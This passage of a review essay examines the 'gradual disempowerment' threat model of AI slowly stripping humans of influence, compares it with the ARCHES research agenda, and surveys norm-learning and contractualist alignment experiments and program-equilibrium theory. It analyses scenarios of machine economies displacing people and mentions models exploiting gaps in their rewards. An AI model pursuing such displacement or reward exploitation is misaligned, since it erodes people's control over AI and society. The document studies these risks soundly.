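The authors also propose strengthening human influence directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. They suggest "AI delegates" that would represent a person's interests faithfully while keeping up with other machines. They want research on how people relate to larger multi-agent systems (groups of many interacting decision-makers).

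The fourth proposal in "Gradual Disempowerment" is research on "ecosystem alignment", which means preserving human values and agency in a society where people, institutions and AI systems all affect one another. The paper suggests borrowing from systems ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. The idea is very close to what Critch called civilizational alignment in 2020, and neither he nor the paper supplies a method for achieving it. The paper says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

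### The debt to ARCHES

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites ARCHES once, in its review of earlier AI research. That sentence describes ARCHES as a discussion of the existential risks AI development might bring and a call for researchers to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting. The same review gives much more space to Critch's 2024 post on industrial dehumanization and quotes it at length.

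The words about side effects come from the overview at the start of ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger refer readers to their chapter on one person with many AI systems for more detail. Directions 27 and 29 are in a different chapter, on many people with many systems, so following the citation would not lead a reader to either of them.

The rest of the text shows no sign of the two directions. It doesn't mention either by number, and it doesn't contain the phrase "social contract" or the noun "delegation", although it does use the related term "AI delegates". "Equilibria" occurs once, in a passage about cultural practices. These findings apply to the version posted online in January 2025.

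One thin citation doesn't show much, because the review is brief about other work too. For instance, it cites a 2019 essay by Christiano for the view that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although one of that essay's two scenarios ends in a fairly sudden loss of control. It matters more that the authors don't mention the ARCHES scenario closest to their own argument, in which people are economically displaced and lose their "trade leverage".

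| Subject | Critch and Krueger, 2020 | *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | Shared or new in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic displacement | Automated companies replace workers and human-run firms until a machine economy can sustain itself | AI replaces workers and then decision-makers, and households' share of income falls | Shared |
| Loss of bargaining power | People have nothing left to trade with the companies | People lose leverage over companies, governments and culture | Shared for companies; the general theory of implicit alignment is new |
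| Culture | Only related worries: people grow weaker, and public debate about AI risk deteriorates | Machines create and spread culture, which then need not suit people | New |
| The state | AI might manipulate nations into giving up their resources | Governments no longer depend on citizens for taxes, administration or security | New |
| Proposed research | 29 mostly technical directions, among them social contract learning and human-compatible equilibria | Measurement, limits on AI, stronger human institutions and ecosystem alignment | The aim of keeping people relevant is shared; the programme is new |

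The two works also differ on what counts as a catastrophe. ARCHES dealt only with extinction, while *Gradual Disempowerment* treats a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe in itself, and extinction as one way it could end. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger described an intermediate case, in which AI leads humanity to extinction and people could stop it at every point but never do. They thought this case might be very important but set it aside. The early stages of gradual disempowerment look much like it, and implicit alignment helps explain how people might go from failing to act to being unable to act.

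The research proposals in the two papers have less in common than their shared author might suggest. Most of the limits proposed in 2025 would legally require keeping people in their roles even where replacing them would be profitable, so someone would always have a reason to evade the rules. Direction 29 in ARCHES was meant to remove that reason. The 2025 proposal for AI delegates is a little closer to Direction 29, since a person with a fast and faithful representative might cost less to keep involved. But Kulveit and colleagues do not analyze whether a society full of such delegates would be stable, which is the focus of Direction 29. They also do not discuss how an AI system might learn the unwritten terms of a society, which is the focus of Direction 27.

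The paper describes the same problem as the displacement scenario in ARCHES and takes the analysis much further, but it does not take up the two research directions that might have addressed that problem. Krueger co-wrote both papers, so he almost certainly knew both directions well.

### Would loyal AI advisers prevent it?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a more pessimistic view than the paper's. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he called gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, even if every AI system faithfully serves its user and developer. He thought people were unlikely to survive it for long.

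Other readers thought that faithful AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. One of them commented on the LessWrong copy of the essay that gradual disempowerment was a problem but not really an existential threat by itself, and referred to the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger for the reasons.

The objection extends Christiano's point about shareholders to anyone who holds power. Suppose that AI systems do what their users want and cost no more to run than systems that don't. A president or board member considering a new arrangement can ask an AI where it will lead, and choose a different one if the AI predicts that they will end up with no influence. They only need to want to keep their own power, and don't have to be public-spirited or reach an agreement with their rivals. Some people would then remain in charge, though perhaps very few. The danger would instead be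 a small group seizing control with the help of AI, and many of the remedies in the 2025 paper would do little to prevent that.

Defenders of the paper reply that most AI systems will serve companies, ministries and armies, and that these institutions serve human interests less than they appear to. An AI that pursues a ministry's goals perfectly could leave the minister with nothing to decide. Even today, many leaders serve the organizations they supposedly run. This fairly describes most officials, but it is less convincing about the people at the very top. A founder who controls a company's shares can surely insist on a personal adviser.

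A stronger reply is that competition can lead people to accept a risk they understand. Suppose a company's AI offers to build a successor that will beat every rival, but warns that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. The advice is honest and the board understands it, but the board may well say yes if it expects the company to fail otherwise. Consulting people also takes time, as in Critch's example of the board that cut back its meetings. A treaty might slow everyone down together, but it would have to include nearly all the competitors, since those outside it would keep racing.

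Much therefore depends on how far keeping people in charge sets a group back, and how often. If it causes a single delay of a few months, cautious groups fall a little behind and keep most of their influence. If it sets them back again with each new generation of AI, the losses compound. A group that loses a tenth of its remaining share of power in each of twenty rounds ends up with about 12% of its original share. Nobody has measured the size of these setbacks, so the disagreement is mostly about how dysfunctional people think the world already is.

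The objection also assumes that owners will keep what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good example of relative decline, but it gives little support to the idea that humans in general would end up destitute, because the aristocrats lost out to other people and many of their families stayed rich for generations.

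Critics also asked for a concrete story in which each step is plausible and power ends up with machines instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Critch had written such a story in 2021, called the production web, although readers disputed whether its companies were really aligned. The 2025 paper describes many mechanisms but doesn't tell such a story. This makes it more general, but it also makes it hard to say when a president with a good adviser would have failed to act.

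Part of the dispute is about the word "existential". If a few hundred people kept control of everything, most of humanity would be disempowered, even though humanity in a narrow sense would still be in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent disempowerment of surviving people as a possible endpoint separate from extinction. Increased automation is not enough to qualify; people must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it. Whether a given case qualifies depends partly on a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. By that standard, Greenblatt and Roger's preferred scenario could still be a catastrophe for nearly everyone, though the blame would lie with people rather than machines.

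Another reason Kulveit and colleagues expect something worse is that people need a lot of land, energy and other resources to live well, and a machine economy could use the same resources to produce more. If nobody with power had a reason to reserve them for people, disempowerment could end in extinction. The objection succeeds only if the few people still in control want to keep the others alive and remain able to do so. Neither seems implausible, and keeping people alive would take only a small share of a very rich economy's resources.

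### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticized the gradual-disempowerment paper in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He examined it together with a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up to the collapse of society. He welcomed the attention both gave to politics, culture and the economy, but thought both still assumed that technology develops by its own logic and that society adjusts to it.

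Jedlička's main complaint is that the feedback loops in both scenarios only make things worse. He argues that real societies also produce negative feedback, which slows or reverses a trend, because people form opinions about a new technology, organize around them and fight over how to use it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects opposing political blocs to form, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and the other of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. The 2025 paper mentions revolt only briefly and assumes that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it.

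Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to disempower people everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy and public debate. Each might adopt AI at a different speed and for different purposes. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that disempowerment would be global, but it is a weaker answer to the competitive pressure behind that claim. If a region automates slowly, its faster neighbours may end up with most of the money and weapons. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues show whether the regional differences would survive such pressure.

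The "social singularity" of his title is the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives. A warning could then help prevent what it predicts. If enough voters came to believe in gradual disempowerment, they might demand the limits on AI that the paper recommends. "Gradual Disempowerment" was presumably written in the hope of such a response, since proposals for new laws and institutions make little sense if the public is bound to stay passive.

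The idea of implicit alignment suggests a reply to Jedlička, although his historical examples are sound. The screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios still needed their scripts. The machine-breakers had less, and he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance works best while employers, governments and armies depend on the people resisting, and AI would erode that dependence. He allows that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, if machines did most of the work and the policing, the people in revolt would have very little to withhold.

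## Has anyone built AI systems that learn a social contract?

Researchers have built AI systems that infer norms by watching how others behave, but only in games and small simulated worlds. Direction 27 in ARCHES aimed for systems that learn the terms on which real people and institutions live together, and no published system appears to have done this.

### What Direction 27 asks for

Social contract theory, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau and earlier philosophers, holds that people's moral or political duties rest on an agreement among them to form the society they live in. Many of the terms are unwritten. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems to respect the terms of such agreements toward many parties, including businesses, states and human civilization. A system that carries out one person's instructions can easily get in the way of everyone else, and they offered Direction 27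 as one example of the research needed to prevent that.

In their illustration, Alice works for a company called Alphacorp and Bob works for Betacorp. On a date, Alice gives Bob the chance to sell Betacorp's widgets to Alphacorp at a price he knows is exorbitant. Betacorp's shareholders would gain from the sale, and neither Alice nor Bob has read the relevant law. Bob may still refuse because he feels Alice should represent her employer more professionally. Alphacorp could fire Alice for acting in bad faith, but that doesn't explain why Bob cares how she represents Alphacorp.

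An AI sales agent built only to serve Betacorp would take the deal. Bob's scruple acts as a safeguard, like the reluctance of officials in Kulveit and colleagues' account of implicit alignment. Software that had learned what Bob knows might preserve part of that safeguard. Direction 27 is therefore more relevant to gradual disempowerment than its absence from the 2025 paper suggests.

But it would preserve only part. Critch and Krueger justify this research direction by treating an existential catastrophe as an extreme disruption of social order, which people might prevent by preventing milder disruptions. Gradual disempowerment need not disrupt anything at first. Most societies allow a company to replace its staff with machines, so an AI system could help a company do this without breaking the present social contract.

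Critch and Krueger proposed self-driving cars as a test bed. When two cars meet, they and their passengers make at least four agents. Each car has to respect the other while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. Large numbers of cars also have to avoid collectively causing traffic jams, which can happen even if each one drives sensibly. Manufacturers therefore have to strike an implicit deal among passengers, other road users and institutions, or the industry will not last. Researchers were already training cars to imitate human drivers and studying how drivers signal to one another through movement.

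Traffic is a sensible place to start because people break its unwritten rules openly and others react at once. But it is an odd choice for anyone worried about displacement, because none of the four agents is a driver whose job the car has taken.

Most of the side effects that Critch and Krueger warn of come from haste. Companies might put many cars on the road before anyone understands how they interact, causing accidents or gridlock. If the cars worked well, other industries might adopt their safety methods in settings where those methods are inadequate.

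ARCHES leaves much of Direction 27 undefined. It doesn't say whose contract a system should learn when two institutions disagree, or when a custom suits most people but harms a few. Self-driving cars can learn from data on human driving, but ARCHES names no equivalent data for business or government. A system trained only on sales records would not learn why Bob refused, and if enough people in Bob's position accept such deals, it would learn to accept them too. ARCHES also doesn't propose a way to measure success.

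### Learning a norm by watching

*Social Contract AI* (Fränken, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment, came closest to the idea. It started from constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write down the principles a model should follow. Here, the assistant was meant to work out a group's principles from its members' behaviour instead. Its only fixed instruction was to find out the group's norms and act on them.

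Fränken and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum such as $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The users were separate instances of the language model GPT-4, each with a short policy such as being selfish when making offers. The assistant started with a random policy. After each round of games, one instance of the model read the record of play and wrote a new policy for the assistant, and another instance then played by that policy without seeing the record. Each simulation ran for five rounds, typically with eight games between users and two between a user and the assistant. They ran 20 simulations for each setting.

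Selfish users offered 0% of the money and altruistic users offered 100%. The assistant's offers closely matched theirs after only one revision of its policy. In a group that was 80% selfish and 20% altruistic, the assistant learned a selfish policy in about 80% of the simulations and an altruistic one in about 20%.

That last result is less fair than it looks, because the mixture appears only across simulations. Within each simulation, the assistant adopted a single side's policy. A real group would have one assistant, which would probably ignore the altruists but might instead ignore everyone else. A social contract between the two sides would need terms that both could accept, and the assistant had no way to find them.

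The learned policies also transferred badly. When Fränken and colleagues trained the assistant on dollars and then had it divide grams of medicine, a policy that had produced selfish offers no longer reliably did so. The offers instead leaned strongly toward the assistant's prior, which the researchers had arbitrarily set to altruistic. They found a similar effect when they trained it on amounts below 1,000 and tested it on amounts in the billions.

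Whether generosity with medicine was a mistake depends on what the group would have wanted. It was a mistake by the standard of the simulated users, who had a blanket instruction to be selfish. But many real people who bargain hard over money would share medicine with someone who needed it, and a record of their dollar offers couldn't show this. A system that learns unwritten terms from behaviour will keep encountering situations that the behaviour it learned from didn't cover.

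The assistant also had trouble when users' manners were misleading. When altruistic users were rude, it learned more slowly and had not fully matched their offers after five rounds. Flattering language from selfish users had a similar effect. Real workplaces are much harder, because people disagree about the norms, break them and change their minds.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) went further by letting several agents learn from one another in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty, so the agents do better if they leave some apples on the trees and someone cleans the river. Some agents are cleaners, some are farmers who owe the cleaners payment, and each has its own territory.

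A newcomer assumes that the others share some set of norms, though it doesn't know which. It watches for behaviour that self-interest can't explain. If an agent walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's territory, the newcomer raises its estimate that a property norm is in force, using Bayes' rule:

P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm) × P(norm)

The newcomer then plans using its ordinary reward minus an expected penalty for each norm it breaks. That penalty is a fixed amount multiplied by the newcomer's confidence that the norm exists.

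In the main test, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. The agents followed five of 68 possible norms. By the end, the learner had adopted 83% of those five on average, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it adopted were real. Some of the extras were harmless near-duplicates, such as a second cleaning rule with a slightly different threshold. Others were superstitions. For example, the learner concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty, because it never saw the experienced agents do so. They never did because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty.

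The learner also failed to learn a real obligation because it was hard to fulfill. Farmers had to chase their cleaners around the orchard to pay them, and often failed to. After 300 steps, the learner assigned only a 40% probability that any such obligation existed.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then let agents die and replaced them with novices. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duty to clean the river died out even when they lived for 600, partly because a novice cleaner had just one other cleaner to learn from. This was a small simulation, and its agents tended to abandon long tasks halfway through. Still, the result points to a difficulty for Direction 27 if displacement is already under way, because once machines have taken over most of a profession, few people remain in it whose conduct could teach the machines its duties.

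Three agents that started with no established norms still converged on shared ones, many of them useless. Nobody had to punish anyone, because the experimenters had built every agent to dislike breaking norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan reasonably point out that designers can often build machines this way. But a commercial designer would need a reason to, and a method for learning norms doesn't provide one. Betacorp, for example, would lose money on an agent with Bob's scruples.

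### How well do language models pick up norms?

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human customs, so a model that behaves politely may just be repeating its training data. To separate learning from memory, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms that no model could have known in advance. Some forbid using certain doors or seats, and others set the walking direction, the shape of a queue or the order in which groups may sit down.

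A newcomer controlled by a language model joins a community of scripted characters in a setting like a café or a shop. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Anyone who breaks the hidden norm can still complete the move, but a red cross marks them for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer can no longer update its belief about the norm, and it runs new errands in the same setting and in an unfamiliar one. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and the newcomer succeeds only if it finishes the errand without a single violation.

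The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 55.3% of the time in the familiar setting and 51.3% in the unfamiliar one. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. The errands were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them if violations are ignored. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not discovering the norm.

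People did better, with 88.0%, but that figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Because 50 participants tried two norms each, it is roughly the best of four attempts. It shows that the tasks are solvable but overstates how well an average person would do.

How the models learned is more worrying than their scores. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that it had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other characters make 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but it kept the belief until it was penalized itself. By contrast, most human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

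Learning by breaking rules does little harm when the only penalty is a red cross, but it would be a bad way to learn what is acceptable in a hospital or on an electricity grid. Training raised scores slightly but did not stop models from learning this way. A small model that had never succeeded reached 13.7% on unfamiliar norms after practising both how to act and how to judge others' actions, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did.

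*NormGym* is harder than ordinary life in one respect, because a model can't draw on what it has read about business ethics, as it could if it met Alice and Bob. It is also easier in another, because real communities rarely mark a violation so clearly. *Reading the Room* (2026), another paper on how language models handle norms, notes that people often punish by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule someone broke. A model that revises a belief only after it has been clearly penalized itself would do badly in such a community.

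Other researchers have studied norms that arise among the models themselves. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes experiments in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction and developed a strong collective bias that the individual models lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in conversation have even formed norms of punishing those who fail to punish rule-breakers. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) cautions against treating converging behaviour as proof of a norm, as some researchers do, because agents can behave alike without holding any shared expectation of one another.

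These groups contain many AI systems, as Direction 27 requires, but a contract among machines could be the opposite of what Critch and Krueger wanted. If firms' agents developed their own customs for dealing with one another, people who didn't know them would find it harder to take part. Critch warned in 2020 that machines might displace people by cooperating better among themselves.

### Who decides the terms?

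Norm-learning systems copy bad norms as readily as good ones. Fränken and colleagues' assistant became selfish as quickly as it became generous. Contractualist alignment instead tries to identify the terms an AI system ought to follow by asking what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a version of this idea in 2022. Zhi-Xuan expected AI to fill many roles, such as personal assistants, hiring tools and managers of energy grids, and wanted the public to help decide the norms for each role. A system running a grid might have to treat all citizens equitably, while a personal assistant would protect its user's privacy and refuse to help with aggression toward others. Many alignment researchers had framed alignment as learning and satisfying people's preferences, but those preferences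 conflict, and one all-purpose system that added them up would concentrate a great deal of power.

Such norms are always incomplete, so a system also needs a way to fill the gaps. Zhi-Xuan distinguished three levels of compliance. At the lowest level, a system follows the letter of the rule. At the next, it also infers the unspoken terms, as Bob did. At the highest, it understands what the rule is for and can help people revise it, though people still decide whether to do so.

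One critic replied that human rules work only among humans, with human habits and limitations. Rules on lobbying, for instance, assume that persuading officials takes time and effort, and AI could undermine that assumption without breaking any rules. Zhi-Xuan thought this objection would apply strongly only once AI ran most of the economy. Until then, AI would mostly assist people in existing jobs, and success at that stage would give society time to adjust its laws gradually. Zhi-Xuan conceded that the worry would be very relevant if the transition were sharper. Even in a gradual transition, though, people may have less and less influence over how society adjusts.

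*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed version of the approach. Zhi-Xuan co-wrote the paper, which the group presented at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026. It starts from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision negotiates with full information and unlimited time. Since that is hardly ever possible, the paper proposes that AI systems use shortcuts, choosing among them by how many resources each takes and how accurate it is likely to be.

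A system can save effort in two ways. It can replace negotiation with a simulation of what the parties would say or, with even less effort, a stored answer from an earlier case. It can also settle many cases at once, by fixing how much weight each person's welfare receives or by adopting a simple rule. The methods range from asking everyone about a particular case, which is the most accurate and takes the most effort, to applying a stored rule, which ranks lowest on both.

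Levine and colleagues suggest scoring an agreement with a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together what each party gains compared with having no agreement. If two people can share gains of 10, an even split scores 5 × 5 = 25, a split of 9 and 1 scores 9, and giving everything to one person scores zero. The AI system would choose the method m that maximizes the expected score of the resulting agreement minus the cost of using the method:

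max over m of E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)]

Here Δu is one person's gain in utility and C(m) is the cost of the method, including the cost of asking people for information.

Both parts of the formula cause problems when people are losing influence. Gains depend on what each side could get without a deal. Suppose an employer and a worker can produce 10 units of value together and nothing apart. Nash's formula gives them 5 each. If the employer buys machines that can produce 6 units alone, the formula gives the employer 8 and the worker 2. If the machines can produce all 10, there is nothing left to bargain over. An AI system that faithfully followed this version of contractualism would give people less as they lost bargaining power, instead of correcting for the loss. Levine and colleagues say that other standards could replace Nash's, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject,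 and one of those might protect the worker better.

The cost term matters too, because asking people is slow and simulating them takes fewer resources as AI improves. An efficient system would therefore consult real people less and less. Levine and colleagues treat when to consult people again as a central question, and they suggest actual bargaining for new situations with many parties. But their formula gives no weight to participation for its own sake, and participation is what people lose in gradual disempowerment.

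Their experiment tested the narrower claim that models can trade effort for accuracy. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. For example, an agent might need a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it is out of reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule was right. They prompted four models in four ways: to answer directly, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on the stakes and how unusual the case was.

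Applying rules took little computation and worked on the easy cases but often failed on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation got nearly everything right but took the most computation. Letting the model choose fell between the two, and helped most with the smallest model, o4-mini. The success of simulated negotiation is limited evidence, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal that the simulation is meant to approximate. The models showed that they could follow the method, but nobody tested whether an actual absent colleague would have agreed.

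Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, use "contract" in a different sense, for a pairing of a language model's action with the reward it receives from a developer or user. No developer can specify a reward for every situation, so the contract is always incomplete, and models exploit the gaps. For example, a model rewarded for being helpful may learn to write long answers because they score well. Human contracts are also incomplete, and societies rely on social norms, economic institutions and law to deal with the gaps. Stańczak and colleagues propose borrowing from all three, for example by updating models as norms change, balancing the preferences of different groups, or training models on written principles.

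Stańczak and colleagues report no experiment. The most relevant part of their paper is a dissenting view at the end that the contract metaphor turns a political question into a technical one. On this view, the gaps in a model's objectives are an opportunity, because teachers, patients or judges could keep filling them as their values develop. That would give people a continuing role that a perfectly specified system would not need. They call for interfaces and institutions to support this, but they don't show how users would keep their influence if a company found it cheaper to do without them.

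### How closely does this work follow ARCHES?

None of these works shares an author with ARCHES, and only Zhi-Xuan's 2022 proposal cites it. They differ in how many people and AI systems they cover.

| Work | People | AI systems | Cites ARCHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan's 2022 proposal | Many, in principle | Many, in principle | Yes, but not Direction 27 |
| Fränken and colleagues | A simulated group | One assistant | No |
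| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | None | Up to six learning agents | No |
| Stańczak and colleagues | Developers and many users | Mostly one model | No |
| Levine and colleagues | Characters in written cases | One model per case | No |
| Li and colleagues | None in the community | One model among scripted characters | No |

Zhi-Xuan's proposal comes closest to taking up the ARCHES agenda. Zhi-Xuan credits ARCHES as one of the proposal's sources and quotes both its multiplicity thesis and its advice to prepare early for a world of many people and many AI systems. The proposal's central idea, that AI systems should learn the unspoken terms of overlapping social contracts, is almost the same as Direction 27. But Zhi-Xuan doesn't mention that direction, and drew the idea of an incomplete social contract from elsewhere.

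That other source is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, which compared AI alignment to the problem of incomplete contracts a year before ARCHES appeared. Both Levine and colleagues and Stańczak and colleagues cite it, and Gillian Hadfield co-wrote *NormGym* and the paper by Stańczak and colleagues. Fränken and colleagues drew on cognitive science research about how people reach tacit agreements. These researchers came to the problem from other work and would probably have reached it even if Critch and Krueger had never written about it. Stańczak and colleagues did know some of Krueger's work, since they cite an earlier alignment paper he co-wrote.

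ARCHES may still have had some indirect influence. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, and Levine and colleagues, both cite the 2022 proposal, which cites ARCHES. There is also a personal link to the 2025 paper, since Zhi-Xuan thanked one of its authors, Nora Ammann, among others, for comments on the proposal. Neither link shows that anyone was working specifically on Direction 27. The methods show no further sign of borrowing, and none of the experiments used self-driving cars, the only test bed ARCHES suggested.

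The 2025 paper had no visible influence on this work either. Neither Stańczak and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues cite it, although the conference version of the Levine paper cites work from 2026. Both groups worry about AI systems that misjudge what people want, and pay little attention to people losing the power to insist on it.

Measured against Direction 27, the experiments have made real progress on inferring a norm from behaviour, and *NormGym* supplies a measure of success that ARCHES lacked. The experiments have not covered the case of many people with many systems, in which agents serve owners with competing interests. Bob's decision tests his character because Betacorp would profit if he said yes. An experiment on this kind of decision would need agents working for rival owners, real people outside both firms who could object, and a norm that costs the owners money to respect.

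## Are there stable roles in which people would not be replaced by AI?

The only roles that look safe from replacement are those in which somebody values having a person. Since 2020, theorists have learned a good deal about how programs that read one another's code can cooperate, and other researchers have modelled when AI replaces people. Direction 29 in ARCHES called for work combining these two lines of research, but nobody appears to have done it.

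### What Direction 29 asks for

Critch and Krueger introduce the direction with the example of Alice, a business owner who starts a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay specialist firms to write pages that rank highly in Google's search results, so Alice hires one of these firms to handle her layout. When she still falls behind, she lets it choose her headlines. Eventually it writes whole posts for her by imitating those of more successful companies. At each step Alice did better by handing over a little more of the work, so her role as a writer was never stable, even though nobody forced her out.

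A person may lose a role to software by being too slow or by making worse decisions. Critch and Krueger add a third reason. People cannot let others inspect their thoughts, while a computer can keep a record of its internal processes. Where a job depends on trust, a partner may prefer software it can check to an honest person it can't. This advantage is still partly hypothetical, since today's neural networks are hard to inspect too.

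Any of the three could lead to economic displacement, the Type 2b risk. Critch and Krueger therefore wanted researchers to look for economic and social roles in which nobody would have much incentive to replace a person. Their one trivial example is a game in which the other side asks "Are you human?" and pays only those who pass the check. They ask whether this is the only kind of game in which a person would be irreplaceable.

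Some roles are already reserved for people. Chess players still compete in human-only tournaments, although computers have played better chess for decades. But checking that a person holds a role doesn't ensure that the person does the work, since a lawyer can sign a document that a machine wrote. Such checks also last only as long as someone wants them. Concertgoers who came to hear a pianist will insist on one, but a company that employs people only because the law requires it will look for a way around the law.

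Alice's story also leaves out the important case of an employee. Alice owned the business, so she kept the extra income when the firm took over her writing. An employer would have made the same decision about an employee for the same reasons, and the employee would have lost her wages.

### Replacing a strategy and replacing a player

The tool that Critch and Krueger suggested comes from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and earn 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

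In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version of the game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with CliqueBot, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit CliqueBot, both earn 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and earn at most 1. The two copies are therefore in program equilibrium, and they cooperate where players choosing their moves directly would not.

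Critch and Krueger chose program equilibrium because it concerns replacement. When a Nash equilibrium breaks down, a player stays in the game and changes strategy, but when a program equilibrium does, an owner replaces the whole agent, much as a firm replaces an employee with software.

A person is not a program, so Critch and Krueger defined a human-compatible equilibrium informally as a triple (H, P, Q), where H is the human, Q is the AI system, and P is a program that models how H makes decisions. P and Q must be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q must be an excellent predictor of H's. This would give some assurance that H and Q have a stable relationship, but only to the extent that people and Q would rely on P as a model of H. For early experiments, they suggested taking P from cognitive science, where researchers already model human decisions as programs with an element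 of chance.

The definition has a gap that they do not discuss. If P predicts H almost perfectly, it can also do H's job almost as well as H. The equilibrium guarantees that no other program would earn more than P, but an owner might still save H's wages by running P in H's place. H keeps the role only if P costs at least as much to run as H costs to employ, or if someone values H being human.

### A worked example

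The following figures are invented, but they show how a person's place can depend on verification. Suppose a person works with a partner program Q, which stays fixed. Q cooperates only if it can verify that its counterpart will cooperate, and it manages to verify the person with probability q. If it succeeds, both cooperate and the person earns 3. If it fails, both defect and the person earns 1. On average, the person earns

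3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Q can always verify transparent software, which would earn 3 − c, where c is the extra cost of using it. The gain from replacing the person is the difference:

(3 − c) − (1 + 2q) = 2(1 − q) − c

| Chance that Q verifies the person (q) | Extra cost of software (c) | Person earns | Software earns | Gain from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
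| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

When the software is expensive, the person keeps the role even though Q fails to verify them a fifth of the time. When the software's extra cost falls to 0.1, replacing the person becomes worthwhile unless there is a reward of at least 0.3 for being human. Better verification would also keep the person in the role, but the verification rate q would have to rise to 0.95, and approach 1 as the extra cost approached zero.

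Verification addresses only one of the three reasons for replacement. If the software is also faster or makes better decisions, those benefits may outweigh its cost, making c negative. A person would then lose the role even if Q could verify them every time.

The example covers only the human's side of the equilibrium. For the equilibrium to hold, Q's owner must also have nothing to gain by replacing Q. If the person cooperates whenever Q has verified them, the owner could earn 5 instead of 3 by substituting a program that looks like Q but defects. To prevent this, the person needs a way to verify Q, and few people could read its code, let alone prove anything about it.

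### How transparent programs come to cooperate

CliqueBot is fragile, because it would defect against a copy of itself that contained one extra space. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proof of cooperation instead of matching code. Its main example is DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC reads the other program's code and searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

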